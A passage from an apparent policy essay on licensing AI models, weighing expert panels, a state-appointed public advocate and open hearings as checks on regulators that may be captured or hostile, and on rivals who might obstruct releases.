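| Finding errors | Wrongful refusals only. | Wrongful approvals too, if the flaw is visible in the published file. | Wrongful approvals, including flaws in confidential evidence. |
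| Resisting abuse of power | Protects developers from a hostile regulator. Nobody can challenge a lenient one. | Outsiders can challenge a lenient regulator, unless its own rules keep them out. | Depends on who appoints and pays the panel and the advocate. |

The advocate would have the best chance of catching the one-hour test, because its experts would read the whole file and could ask the panel to question the developer about it. They might still miss it, because an office of 15 people will overlook things that thousands of outside researchers would not. The office should therefore have to accept tips from the public and explain in writing why it did not pursue a serious tip.

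An expert panel and an advocate would do little to help a developer if the regulator refused to license its safe model out of hostility. Each design would also need to give the developer a hearing of its own, with a deadline that the agency could not meet by refusing to hold the hearing, as the FDA did with Vanda.

For a hosted model, combining the panel and advocate seems best, mainly because they can finish before the model is obsolete. Outsiders could raise objections afterward, while the model operates under a provisional license. For published weights, getting the answer right matters more than speed, so it would make sense to also hear admitted outsiders before the release.

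### Captured regulators and obstructive rivals

The argument for open hearings is strongest when the regulator itself is biased. An agency may approve a dangerous model because it depends on a few developers for information or hopes to please a president who wants American companies to win. It may also refuse a safe model to punish a company. An outsider with a right to a hearing can start one without the consent of the agency or the president. An expert panel offers little protection if the agency can stop convening it, and the FDA held no advisory committee meetings for most of a year. A public advocate also offers little if the president who controls the regulator can dismiss the advocate.

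That right is less secure than it sounds, as Fasken's exclusion from the Texas case showed. An outsider's hearing can check a captured agency only if someone outside the agency decides who is admitted, or if a court can review each refusal quickly and in full.

Opponents of open hearings reply that few participants will be worried citizens. An AI company would have a stronger reason to obstruct a rival than the brand-name drug makers that petitioned against generics. When a leading model leads for only 75 days, a rival that delays it by two months takes away most of that time. Groups that oppose AI in general could file weak objections to every model.

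Both sides are describing real behavior, and the drug petitions suggest that which behavior to expect depends on whether an objection can delay a release. Objecting to a drug was worthwhile because it could delay a competitor. If an objection to a hosted model does not stop the release, a rival gains little from a weak one, although it could still cause bad publicity and legal bills. The obstruction argument would then be much weaker for hosted models, but just as strong for published weights, where an objection is useful only if it delays the release.

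For weights, the law could bar competitors from becoming parties, but it should still let them send evidence to the advocate, because a rival laboratory may be the only organization outside the developer with the computers and staff to find a serious flaw. The advocate, who would have no product to protect, would decide whether to use the evidence.

If the president appointed the advocate, one election could put the regulator and its main critic under the same control. State attorneys general could instead choose the advocate jointly. In seven states, the attorney general already appoints the utility advocate. A fee on license applications could fund the office so that it did not depend on yearly appropriations. A developer could fairly complain that it was paying for its own opponent, and the attorneys general might choose someone hostile to the industry. But the advocate could only argue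 and appeal. Only the regulator could refuse the license, and if it did, the developer would have its own hearing.
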